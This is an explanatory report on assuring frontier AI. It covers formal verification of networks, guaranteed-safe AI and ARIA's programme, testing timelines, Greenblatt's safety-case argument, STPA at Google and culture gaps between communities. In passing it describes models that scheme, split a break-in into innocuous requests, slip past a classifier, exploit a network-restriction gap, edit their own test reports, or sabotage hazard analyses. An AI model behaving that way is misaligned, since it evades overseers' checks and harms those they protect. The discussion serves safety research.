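A verifier can recover some of this precision by splitting the problem into cases. If b lies in [0, 0.1], the two nodes lie in [1.5, 2.2] and [1.8, 2.5], so their sum lies in [3.3, 4.7]. The other half of b's range gives the same result. The sum is above 3.2 in both cases, so the label is right everywhere. One split was enough here, but each further round of splitting can double the number of cases. The best tools also track how each node depends on the original inputs, which tightens the bounds and reduces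 the splitting.

### From 300 nodes to 138 million parameters

Early verification tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 networks with 300 nodes each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

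Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Each ReLU either passes on its value or outputs zero, so 300 of them allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. In practice, their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs, and later tools have greatly improved on it.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the state of the art in July 2026. Each tool in the competition received a network, a property and a time limit, and had to prove the property or find a counterexample. The networks included these:

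| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | Everything in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is suitable throughout a range of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when any pixels change by up to 1/255 of their range |
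| Generator of road pictures | up to 68 million | 5 | The picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when one, several or all pixels change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the tasks in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That rate is a poor guide to networks in general, because the people who propose the tasks also choose the networks and time limits. Only 18 of the tasks used VGG16, the largest network, and that set of tasks dates from 2022.

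Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but the largest openly available language models have about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The gap is much wider for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A trillion-parameter model has over ten million times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer in the table, whose designers cut the number of layers to two or three because transformers are hard to verify.

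Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks was trained this way to classify small colour photographs. It labels 83.5 per cent of them correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 per cent. For a similar network trained to withstand pixel changes four times as large, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary classifiers label well over 95 per cent of these photographs correctly. A company that sells a general-purpose model would find it hard to accept such a loss in return for a proof about tiny pixel changes.

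### What researchers can prove about language models

Local robustness is also a less natural property for text. Two photographs that differ by a tiny amount in every pixel look the same to a person, so a small ε is a sensible way to define which images a model should treat alike. The number of changed words is a poor equivalent for text, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while changing every word. Checking every prompt individually is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of only 20 tokens.

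The designers of the chatbot filter in the table dealt with this by using a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They generated paraphrases of a sentence, found the smallest box containing all of the paraphrases' lists, and used the verifiers to check whether the filter gives the same answer throughout the box. A new paraphrase could still fall outside the box, and the proof leaves out the much larger language model that produces the numbers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its guarantees for safety filters cover only the last step, where the filter assigns a class, and an attacker's text goes through the unverified part first.

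Researchers working with larger language models have had to accept weaker guarantees. *BlockCert* (2025), for example, covers a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its error bounds come from measurements on a set of test prompts, and it explicitly claims no guarantee for all possible inputs.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies formal verification to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters by fixing the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and therefore to each possible response. BEAVER explores responses from most to least likely, and a separate program called an oracle passes or fails each complete one. Suppose the responses that have passed so far account for 60 per cent of the total probability, and those that have failed account for 5 per cent. The chance of an acceptable response must then be between 60 and 95 per cent, because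 the remaining 35 per cent has not been checked. Further exploration narrows this range.

This proof about a large model shows that size doesn't rule out every kind of guarantee, but it applies to only one prompt, and attackers can choose others. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues verified a random sample and calculated a confidence interval. They call a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable response is below a chosen threshold. For every model and task they tried, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts in the population they sampled were risky. A result like this could be strong evidence against releasing a model. A good result would be weaker evidence in favour, because attackers may write prompts unlike those in the sample.

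### Why nobody can specify "no useful help with a weapon"

BEAVER also works only as well as its oracle. The oracle can find leaked email addresses by comparing strings of text, but Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the oracle they chose.

A developer that wanted to prove its model gives no useful help with a weapon would need a predicate, meaning a function that takes a response and returns true or false. Whether a response is useful depends on what the reader already knows, what equipment they have and what else they have asked. An explanation of how a hospital backs up its records helps both a new IT employee and someone planning to destroy the backups. In the earlier release example, the model learned to split a break-in into small requests that each looked harmless, so a predicate that judged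 one response at a time would pass all of them.

The developer could train a classifier to recognise harmful responses and use its output as the predicate. A classifier is an exact mathematical function, so this would be a formal specification. Suppose the classifier misses 2 per cent of harmful responses in a test, and the developer manages to prove that its model never produces a response the classifier would flag. Any harmful response the model gives must then be one the classifier misses, and the proof doesn't limit how often this happens. The 2 per cent miss rate doesn't limit it either, because the model's responses may be nothing like those in the test. If the developer also trained the model to satisfy the classifier, it may have taught the model to phrase harmful answers in ways the classifier misses.

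The collision-avoidance networks didn't have this problem. Their inputs were physical quantities, and engineers could express "far enough away" as a number. Some rules for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, are almost as exact. A company could forbid an agent from emailing anyone outside the hospital after opening a patient's record, and ordinary software can detect both actions. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, monitors can now check rules about the order of an agent's actions with milliseconds of delay per rule. The survey lists translating ordinary language into formal rules as an open problem. Even a perfectly enforced rule would miss whatever its author didn't think of, such as an agent putting the patient's details in a calendar invitation.

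### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark proposed a more ambitious use of proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want the developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems to have to show that those systems are safe, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do. Their proposal has three parts:

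- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish only that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

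For an AI that schedules power stations, the world model would describe the electricity grid, and the specification would require that no line carry more than its rated load. The AI would propose a schedule, and a "gatekeeper" would pass it on only with a proof that the chance of an overload is below, say, one in a million. The proof is about the schedule, so nobody has to analyse the AI's weights, and the AI's size is no longer an obstacle. The specification problem also changes, because the designers need to define a harmful effect on the grid, not a harmful piece of text.

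Critics objected that year that such a proof applies to the world model, and to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Physicists and engineers have good equations for a power grid, but nobody has comparable ones for a human body or a society. Even complete equations would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which for an epidemic might include the health and movements of millions of people. The proof also stops applying if someone rewires the machine after the verifier has approved it, so inspectors would have to keep checking that the machine still matches its description.

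In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic estimates that one kind of proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also thinks that building only formally verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Supporters reply that past experience is a poor guide. They argue that engineers seldom used formal methods because proofs took so much work, and that AI is reducing that work. They also expect more capable attackers to make strong guarantees more valuable. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. However, drug companies get those bounds from trials on patients, so the comparison supports measuring risk more than it supports proving safety.

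Tegmark also describes a demonstration in which his group's software analysed a network that had learned to add numbers, extracted its method as Python code, and helped prove that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, but it is a clever way around the size problem, because short code is much easier to verify than a network. However, addition has an exact specification, so the demonstration doesn't help with the other obstacle.

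The critics' objections are convincing for engineered viruses and mass manipulation, where there is neither a world model nor a specification. They are much weaker for a power grid, where engineers already use mathematical models to make safety decisions.

### What ARIA's programme has done since

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

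The programme has since moved away from that plan. ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, and that he expected frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had proved wrong.

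Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that £18 million went from the cancelled AI work to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware. Their targets include systems containing AI agents, and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

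ARIA's stated reasons for changing its plan are the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement. It did not report that anyone had tried and failed to build a gatekeeper for a frontier model, so the change isn't evidence that the original proposal can't work. But the new projects are mostly in areas where specifications are easiest to write, and they won't test the proposal on the cases its critics thought hopeless. The programme ends in late 2027.

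### What changes when AI writes the proofs

The best-known formally verified software is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Its original proof took about 20 person-years and covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code. This was worth the effort where security mattered enough. In a US military research programme, components like seL4 held up when skilled attackers tried to break into real systems, including a helicopter. Few companies could afford to do the same for the millions of lines in an ordinary product.

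AI is making formal proofs less expensive to produce. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold with respect to formal proof". Proofs suit these models because nobody has to trust the models to get them right. Engineers write the statement they want to prove in a language such as Lean, the model suggests a proof, and a small, ordinary program called a kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects incorrect proofs, so the model needs to succeed only once, even after a thousand failures. The remaining costs are computing power and access to the best models.

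AI can also write verification tools. At Stony Brook University, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a verifier for neural networks, in two months. It came second of 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, compared with 94 for the tool in fourth place. However, Vibecheck worked on the same small networks as the other tools. Better tools can handle larger networks, but the verification problem remains NP-complete.

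Frontier developers would probably benefit sooner from verifying the ordinary software around the model, such as the firewall that keeps a training job off the internet, the system that controls who can copy the weights, and the program that shuts a job down. One of OpenAI's breaches in 2026 happened because a model found a gap in its network restrictions. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration of ARIA's tools was a formally verified firewall. A developer could try to prove that its firewall never lets data out of the training network to an address that isn't on an approved list, which is a short specification that an engineer can read.

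But AI helps much less with establishing that a specification is the right one. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a verified program that sorts a list, and the AI specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the kernel will accept the proof. The AI left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. *Grading the Graders* (2026) identifies the same gap in systems that use Lean to check an AI's reasoning, where the kernel checks the proofs but the AI still writes the statements being proved.

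The firewall could fail in the same way. Suppose the approved list includes a server that supplies software packages but also forwards requests to other websites. A model could then reach the whole internet even though the firewall worked exactly as its engineers had proved it would. AI can search for such cases and show them to the engineers, who would recognise the mistake at once and remove the server or restrict what it forwards. ARIA is funding AI tools that reveal such edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann expects these tools to matter more as proofs become easier to produce, because people will then have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions.

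The same approach works less well for "no useful help with a weapon". An AI could draft a definition and produce a thousand borderline responses to test it. Experts would have to judge each one, they would disagree about some, and their judgments would go out of date as public knowledge changed. The result might be a better classifier, which a developer should want, but a proof checker's kernel cannot detect whether a definition matches what people meant. If the AI that drafts the definition is also the one under test, its developer has an extra reason to distrust the draft.

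Missing specifications and the models' size are therefore a good explanation for why developers don't formally verify their models, but not for why their published frameworks also leave out verification of the firewalls and access controls around those models. Cost was enough to explain that omission until late 2025, when the developers' own models became good at writing proofs, and it has been a weaker explanation since. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build formally verified software, although he doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

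## The view that AI development moves too fast for the methods

People who think AI development moves too fast for classical assurance argue that, although AI has made proofs easier to produce, a proof is of little use if the developer replaces the model before anyone has worked out what to prove. They say much the same about hazard analysis and safety cases. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power spend years on a design that stays largely the same while they examine it. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and the FAA approved it in March 2017, although it was a new version of an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s. British regulators assessed the reactor design for the Hinkley Point C power station from 2007 to 2012.

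Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a new version came out every two to four months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A five-year assessment of Opus 4 would finish in 2030. Customers also keep finding new uses for a model after its release, so the assessors' description of its uses would go out of date even sooner.

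OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it doesn't assume it can predict every problem from theory, so it moves forward in small steps, tests systems in the real world and learns from the results. This approach is sensible for harms that a company can notice and correct, but much less reassuring for losses that must not happen even once, which are the kind safety engineers developed their methods to prevent.

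### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (article reproduced in Bernie Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, 2025). Eight people familiar with the tests told her that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some of the people testing o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers would probably have missed them in a week.

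Criddle's sources also complained that OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models but had done so only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. Such a test might involve training a model on virology data to see how much it could then help someone make a virus more transmissible. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that o3-mini's safety report gives a result from this kind of test only for the earlier GPT-4o.

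The other complaint was that testers often examined a "checkpoint", an earlier version of the model that OpenAI then trained further. The release committee in the hospital example made the same mistake by relying on a test from early March.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. It attributed the shorter testing to efficiencies such as automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

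Automation works well for existing tests, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It helps less with discovering an ability that nobody thought to test for, which took two months with GPT-4.

OpenAI had six months with GPT-4 before releasing it, but published neither a safety case nor a full hazard analysis. If lack of time were the main obstacle, the slower releases of 2023 should have come with more of this work than the faster ones of 2025.

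### Greenblatt's argument from short timelines

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, made a more careful argument about pace, limited to "high-assurance" safety cases. He means thorough, auditable arguments that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and he suggests limiting the total risk over a company's lifetime to about 0.25 per cent. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at practically all intellectual work, he thinks they have less than a 20 per cent chance of making such a case for it. He also expects that no company would hold back on its own just because it couldn't make one.

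Greenblatt's first premise is about security. A convincing case would have to show that nobody can steal the model's weights, even if the world's most capable intelligence agency makes the theft a top priority. He doubts that any company could reach that standard in four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity.

The second premise is about scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while it pursues aims of its own. Greenblatt thinks that current tests can't rule this out. Suppose the evidence turns out unusually well and lowers the estimated probability of scheming to 3 per cent, which he considers only about 15 per cent likely. To get from there to 0.25 per cent, the company must still reduce the risk by a factor of:

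3 / 0.25 = 12

Monitoring and confinement could supply part of this. But he thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that such controls cannot achieve a tenfold reduction at a price a competitive company could pay.

The calculation treats an uncontrolled scheming model as certain to cause a catastrophe. If only half of such models would cause one, a factor of six would be enough. His argument still holds fairly well, because the company must also fit the risk of theft into the same 0.25 per cent.

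Greenblatt distinguishes between a model being safe and its developers being able to show that it is. A model might have an 80 per cent chance of being harmless while its developers have no way to tell whether it is. A safety case requires developers to show that the model is safe in a way that other people can check.

He also considers whether earlier AI systems could do the missing work. On optimistic assumptions, a company might have one year with AI that triples the speed of research and another with AI that multiplies it by ten. He halves the benefit to allow for delays, which leaves about six years' worth of added work. But five of those years come from the faster systems, and the company would first need good reason to believe that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

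Greenblatt also worries that researchers who write a safety case will look for reasons why a model is safe and may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. He would prefer developers to estimate the risk, whatever it turns out to be, and to collect evidence of danger that outsiders would recognise. He thinks a test is most worth building if a bad result would change somebody's decision, or if it helps developers choose the better of two safeguards. He also wants researchers to plan for companies that are in a hurry and spend only a modest part of their resources on safety.

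Safety engineers call the problem with judgment "paper safety". Remedies include Bloomfield and Rushby's counter-cases and OpenAI's rule that someone must write a dissent. In reply to the argument about time, Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that even a company that releases a model without a high-assurance case has to assess the risk somehow, and that a list of ways losses could happen would better inform that assessment.

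Mylius is right about this, and the two positions are closer than they look. An analyst using STPA assumes that the loss can happen and searches for how, so the method doesn't push people towards a reassuring conclusion. Greenblatt's premises show why a hurried company probably couldn't prove that its risk is below 0.25 per cent, but they don't justify skipping the search for hazards if it can be done quickly enough.

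### What STPA cost at Google

Google's experience is a good test of how quick STPA is, because its engineers also change their software constantly. Its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Maps and Cloud running, have used STPA since 2021. Mylius reports that in a pilot that year, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in Google's services. By their account, an analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

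In a December 2024 article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google explained why the company adopted the method. Google used to manage reliability with "error budgets". A team could release changes as fast as it liked until its service had failed a certain amount, and then had to slow down. This resembles OpenAI's idea of learning from deployment. Error budgets stopped being enough once Google's products could cause losses that were unacceptable even once, such as privacy breaches and destroyed data.

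Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with a 2021 outage at Google. An automatic program there reduces the computing resources set aside for any service that doesn't use its full share. It received far too low a figure for one critical service, so it calculated a new share well below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that a person could step in, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. When the wait ended, it made the cut and the service failed.

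The program followed its instructions throughout, so an engineer looking for broken parts would have found little. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if the program reduces the share when the service needs the resources, and then check where the program gets its information. Google's engineers say they have since found hundreds of scenarios this way in some of the company's most complex systems, and that each analysis took "engineer-weeks" of work.

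Smaller systems take much less time to analyse. In a Google podcast, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes analysing a program, not yet built, that would add road closures to Google Maps. Reviewers had approved the design because it seemed simple. The program would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and add whatever was new. In the first hour and a half, Klein and the developers found about three flaws. One was that if the program failed to add a closure, the next comparison would show no difference between the lists, so the closure would never appear. Maps could then direct drivers onto a road closed for a parade.

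Five engineers spent a total of 27 hours on the exercise, about five and a half each, and found seven design flaws. The total includes the time to fix the flaws, which only required rewriting a document. In a conference talk, *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (2025), Klein said that catching critical flaws at this stage had saved months of rework.

STPA also works on programmes run mostly by people. In *STPA for program management*, Ram and Holthaus (2025) describe an analysis of a Google team that selects courses on generative AI for the company's staff. The analysis took about 50 hours, over four months of weekly one-hour meetings. One problem they found was that Google's divisions engaged with the programme unevenly, and their solution was stronger support from leaders.

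All these figures come from people who promote STPA inside Google, and none compares it with the same number of hours of ordinary design review. The analyses were also incomplete. Klein estimates that his team covered about 20 per cent of the control structure, and says that Google's engineers rarely have time to finish an STPA, usually because they find so much early on. His colleague Snover regards the original MIT approach as too absolute for commercial software. Stopping at 20 per cent is reasonable for road closures, but a company trying to prevent a catastrophe would have more reason to finish, which would take several times as much effort.

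Google found teaching engineers the skill harder than finding time for the work. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that registration for a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees never tried the method on their own systems. Google has since turned to short recorded lessons with templates, hoping that engineers will start an analysis while they learn.

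Even so, 27 hours would fit into the week that some o3 testers had, and a five-month part-time pilot could run alongside ordinary work. A frontier developer also wouldn't have to start again with every model because, as Mylius points out, analysts can reuse many parts of an STPA for other products and threats. In the hospital example, most of the analysis concerns the committee, the engineers, the filter and the reports that pass between them. If the company keeps these arrangements for its next model, the analysts need to reconsider only the entries that the new model's abilities affect. If the new model could edit its own test reports, for example, they would have to re-examine everything the committee believes.

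### Language models as analysts

Much of the remaining labour in STPA is tedious enumeration, which language models do quickly. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were among the first to test this, in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. They tried ChatGPT on two systems with published analyses by human experts: a car's automatic emergency brake, and a system that adjusts electricity use to the available supply. They varied how the experts and ChatGPT worked together, from a single short request to a continuing two-way exchange.

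Qi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to do the analysis alone, but that experts who consulted it repeatedly might outperform experts working without it. Instructions written for STPA made its answers more relevant but more cautious and less comprehensive. The trial left out the last two steps, loss scenarios and safety requirements, because one of the published analyses had omitted them. The analysts in the hospital example discovered during those steps that the test report needed a version number.

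By July 2026 researchers had moved from chatting with a model to building software around it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the model proposes the losses, hazards and control diagram. Ordinary code then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't leave out a combination without giving a reason.

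The tool was run with models from five companies on an emergency brake, a drug pump and a drone's landing system. The model with the shortest lists averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system, and the one with the longest averaged 183. These counts measure how much the models wrote, and a longer list may only contain more repetition.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied the tool to itself, since a program that invents safety standards or loses track of its own versions is also a hazard. They had drawn up 21 rules for how such a tool should write an analysis and eight for the system around it, such as logging every request to the model. Given a description of the tool to analyse, two of the strongest models produced 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight system rules. A weaker pair produced 12 and three. The researchers counted matches by keyword search, which is a rough measure.

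A more informative test used 20 requests designed to elicit faults such as invented citations or overstated confidence. Adding the 21 rules to the model's instructions raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe results from 10 to 80 per cent. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

Tools like this could shorten the writing from weeks to hours, but someone still has to judge the 183 entries and decide what to change. If a frontier developer uses its newest model to analyse the hazards of releasing that model, a scheming model could leave out the scenarios that matter most. This is a smaller-scale version of Greenblatt's worry about sabotaged research. The developer could use an older model or a competitor's instead, but different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

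### Safety cases that change with the model

If a company replaces its model every three months, a safety case that takes three months to write is always out of date. Researchers have therefore proposed safety cases that developers update continuously. The main idea is to record what each claim depends on, so that when something changes, the company can see which claims to recheck.

Mylius describes one way to do this by building the case directly from an STPA. The top claim is that the system is safe to release in a particular setting. That claim rests on claims that the company has prevented each loss, then each hazard that leads to the loss, then each unsafe control action and each scenario behind it. Evidence that particular safeguards work supports the lowest claims. A new fact about one safeguard affects only the claims that depend on it.

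Suppose the company in the hospital example replaces version 4 with version 5. Its case might change as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | After the change to version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The committee approves only the version that the testers examined | Software blocks the release of any other version | Still holds if the software is the same |
| The filter stops requests to break into a hospital | A thousand failed attacks on version 4 | Needs new attacks |
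| Staff can withdraw the model within an hour | A rehearsal in June | Holds until the servers or the staff change |

If a user publishes a way round the filter, the second claim fails at once, even though the company hasn't changed the model. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, addresses such outside changes by recommending measurable indicators for the claims in a safety case. The hospital company might track the number of suspicious requests that get past the filter each day. If that number rises above a preset limit, someone has to re-examine the claim and decide whether the model stays available.

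Faster ways of updating a safety case would solve a real problem, since revising one in older industries is often slow manual work. But they wouldn't produce the evidence any sooner. A developer could update the document in an afternoon and still need two months to find out what the new model can do. A well-maintained case would at least show everyone that this evidence is missing at launch.

### Whether developers choose the pace

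Boeing can't sell an airliner until a regulator approves it, but AI companies themselves set most of the deadlines that make AI assurance difficult. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 showed that a leading developer can slow down when it thinks the reason is good enough.

Both pauses were short, however. Greenblatt expects that a pause long enough to produce a high-assurance case would last many years and leave a company unable to keep up with its competitors. He doesn't think a relatively responsible company should pause for that long, because it would lose the means to reduce the danger from less careful ones. A single company therefore mostly has to accept the pace of development when the alternative is a delay of years. But a first STPA of a release process takes a few engineers only days or weeks, so a company that skips it for lack of time is choosing to do so.

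## The view that the two communities have different cultures

Companies that have time for a hazard analysis may still skip it because nobody on their safety staff considers it part of the job. Most AI safety researchers trained in machine learning. They publish in different places from safety engineers, measure progress differently and often mean something else by "safety". In the University of York's *AI safety research communities* (2020), a researcher who had moved from assuring autonomous systems to studying how AI can learn human values described two separate communities working on "AI safety": one with long experience of real machines, and a newer one that concentrated on AI that might one day outperform people.

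### Harm from a system, or the behaviour of a model

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a common definition in safety science, that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that AI researchers have stretched the word through "concept creep", psychologists' term for how words about harm widen over time. "Bullying", for example, used to mean repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child, and now includes adults shunning a colleague. They argue that "safety" in AI has similarly widened to cover milder harms, such as damage to mental wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction. They don't say whether this is progress.

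The two communities disagree more about what can be called safe than about which harms to consider. Safety engineers apply the word to a whole system in a particular use, while AI safety researchers often apply it to a model, and call the model safe if it refuses dangerous requests or does what its developers intended. A longer list of harms wouldn't by itself divide them, since an analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can list "human extinction" as a loss as easily as "loss of the aircraft".

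*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the engineers' complaint that people who build AI "abdicate safety" when they treat a system as safe because it meets its intent. Some critics suspect that this also suits companies commercially. Engineers distinguish meeting requirements from being safe because the intent may itself be harmful. For example, a model that breaks into a hospital network at a criminal's request has met its user's intent.

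The same paper concludes that alignment shouldn't count as part of safety, which goes too far. A model that pursues aims its developers didn't choose could cause harm, and engineers use hazard analysis to find such causes. The OpenAI team that analysed Codex listed alignment as one of six sources of hazards.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object from the other direction. They accept that much technical work on AI safety is safety engineering, but they don't want to define the field that way because that would exclude projects that try to prevent harm from AI without using engineering methods. Drafting a liability law for AI accidents might be one such project. Leveson would probably count it as safety engineering, since her diagrams of who controls what extend to legislatures and courts. Part of this dispute is therefore about how narrowly to read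 "engineering".

### Benchmarks, arguments and forums

Machine learning researchers usually demonstrate progress with a higher score on a benchmark, a set of tasks that others can also run, whereas safety engineers try to improve the argument that a system is safe. Computer scientists at SRI, a research institute in California, write that "testing is not enough", because engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties they rely on. Nobody can yet explain a frontier model in this way, so a developer that fully accepted the principle would have to base most of its argument on the equipment and people around the model.

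In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) complain that AI developers equate good scores for "bias" or "alignment" with safety, although such scores describe only one component. (AUC is a common measure of how well a classifier performs.) The complaint is fair, but benchmarks have advantages. Another laboratory can rerun a benchmark and get a different result, whereas a safety argument can persuade reviewers because it is well written, and the Nimrod aircraft crashed despite having a safety case.

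The two groups also train in different places. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, one route into AI safety is MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. Applications to it have grown about 20-fold in three years. AI safety researchers often publish on preprint servers or the web forum LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields.

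David Krueger, an AI professor, wrote in 2023 about why researchers outside universities avoid the usual academic venues. One of their reasons was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The next year he co-wrote the paper that introduced many of these researchers to safety cases.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) identifies four activities through which the AI safety community formed its values and methods: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It traces many of the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. None of the four activities would normally introduce a newcomer to an accident investigation or a standards committee. Safety engineers, by contrast, developed their idea of safety with customers, regulators,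 insurers and standards bodies, as Fearnley and Habli point out. Ahmed and colleagues studied only one of the two communities in depth, so their paper can't establish how large the difference is.

### Distance from both sides

In 2025, a National Academies committee formally found that machine learning and safety engineering have different "methods, standards, and cultures", which the two communities must reconcile before machine learning can reach its potential in safety-critical systems. Machine learning researchers generally don't model the whole system, write formal specifications or carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Safety standards require components that people can interpret and trace, but how to build such components with machine learning is still a research problem. The committee wants a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields.

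The committee's report contains far more about cars than about frontier AI developers' products. The committee limited "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment, and did not focus on chatbots. It accepted that chatbots can cause harm and that the broader worries about AI may deserve urgent attention, but considered those worries outside its scope.

Other engineers were also unsure what their field should cover. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, asked readers of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter whether their profession could realistically take on the moral, social and economic harms of AI. They still treated this as an open question in May 2024, although both had been presenting assurance methods to AI researchers since at least 2019.

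One systems safety engineer, writing on an effective altruism forum, described talks with AI organisations in which there "always remained a serious scepticism" about whether systems safety applied. The engineer has designed safety cases and attended police-led investigations of failures, and also worries about existential risk from AI. In the engineer's view, some AI safety researchers see that the old frameworks don't transfer cleanly and then reject assurance entirely, while many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is or refuse to accept AI risk as a problem at all.

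This is one person's testimony. The post doesn't identify the organisations or methods discussed, so the sceptics may have been objecting to STPA, to safety cases or to a poor presentation of the methods. The engineer also knew of no meaningful use of systems safety in AI safety, which overlooks OpenAI's analysis of Codex. But the post is useful in showing that the two communities describe the same failure in different language. When the engineer's team wrote rules for autonomous machines, they had to ask how a machine would fail if it interpreted each rule in the dumbest or most inconvenient way. AI safety researchers call this failure specification gaming.

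### What the publication studies measured

If the two communities are separate, they should rarely cite each other. Nobody appears to have published a count of citations between systems safety and AI safety, so the evidence comes from studies designed to measure something else.

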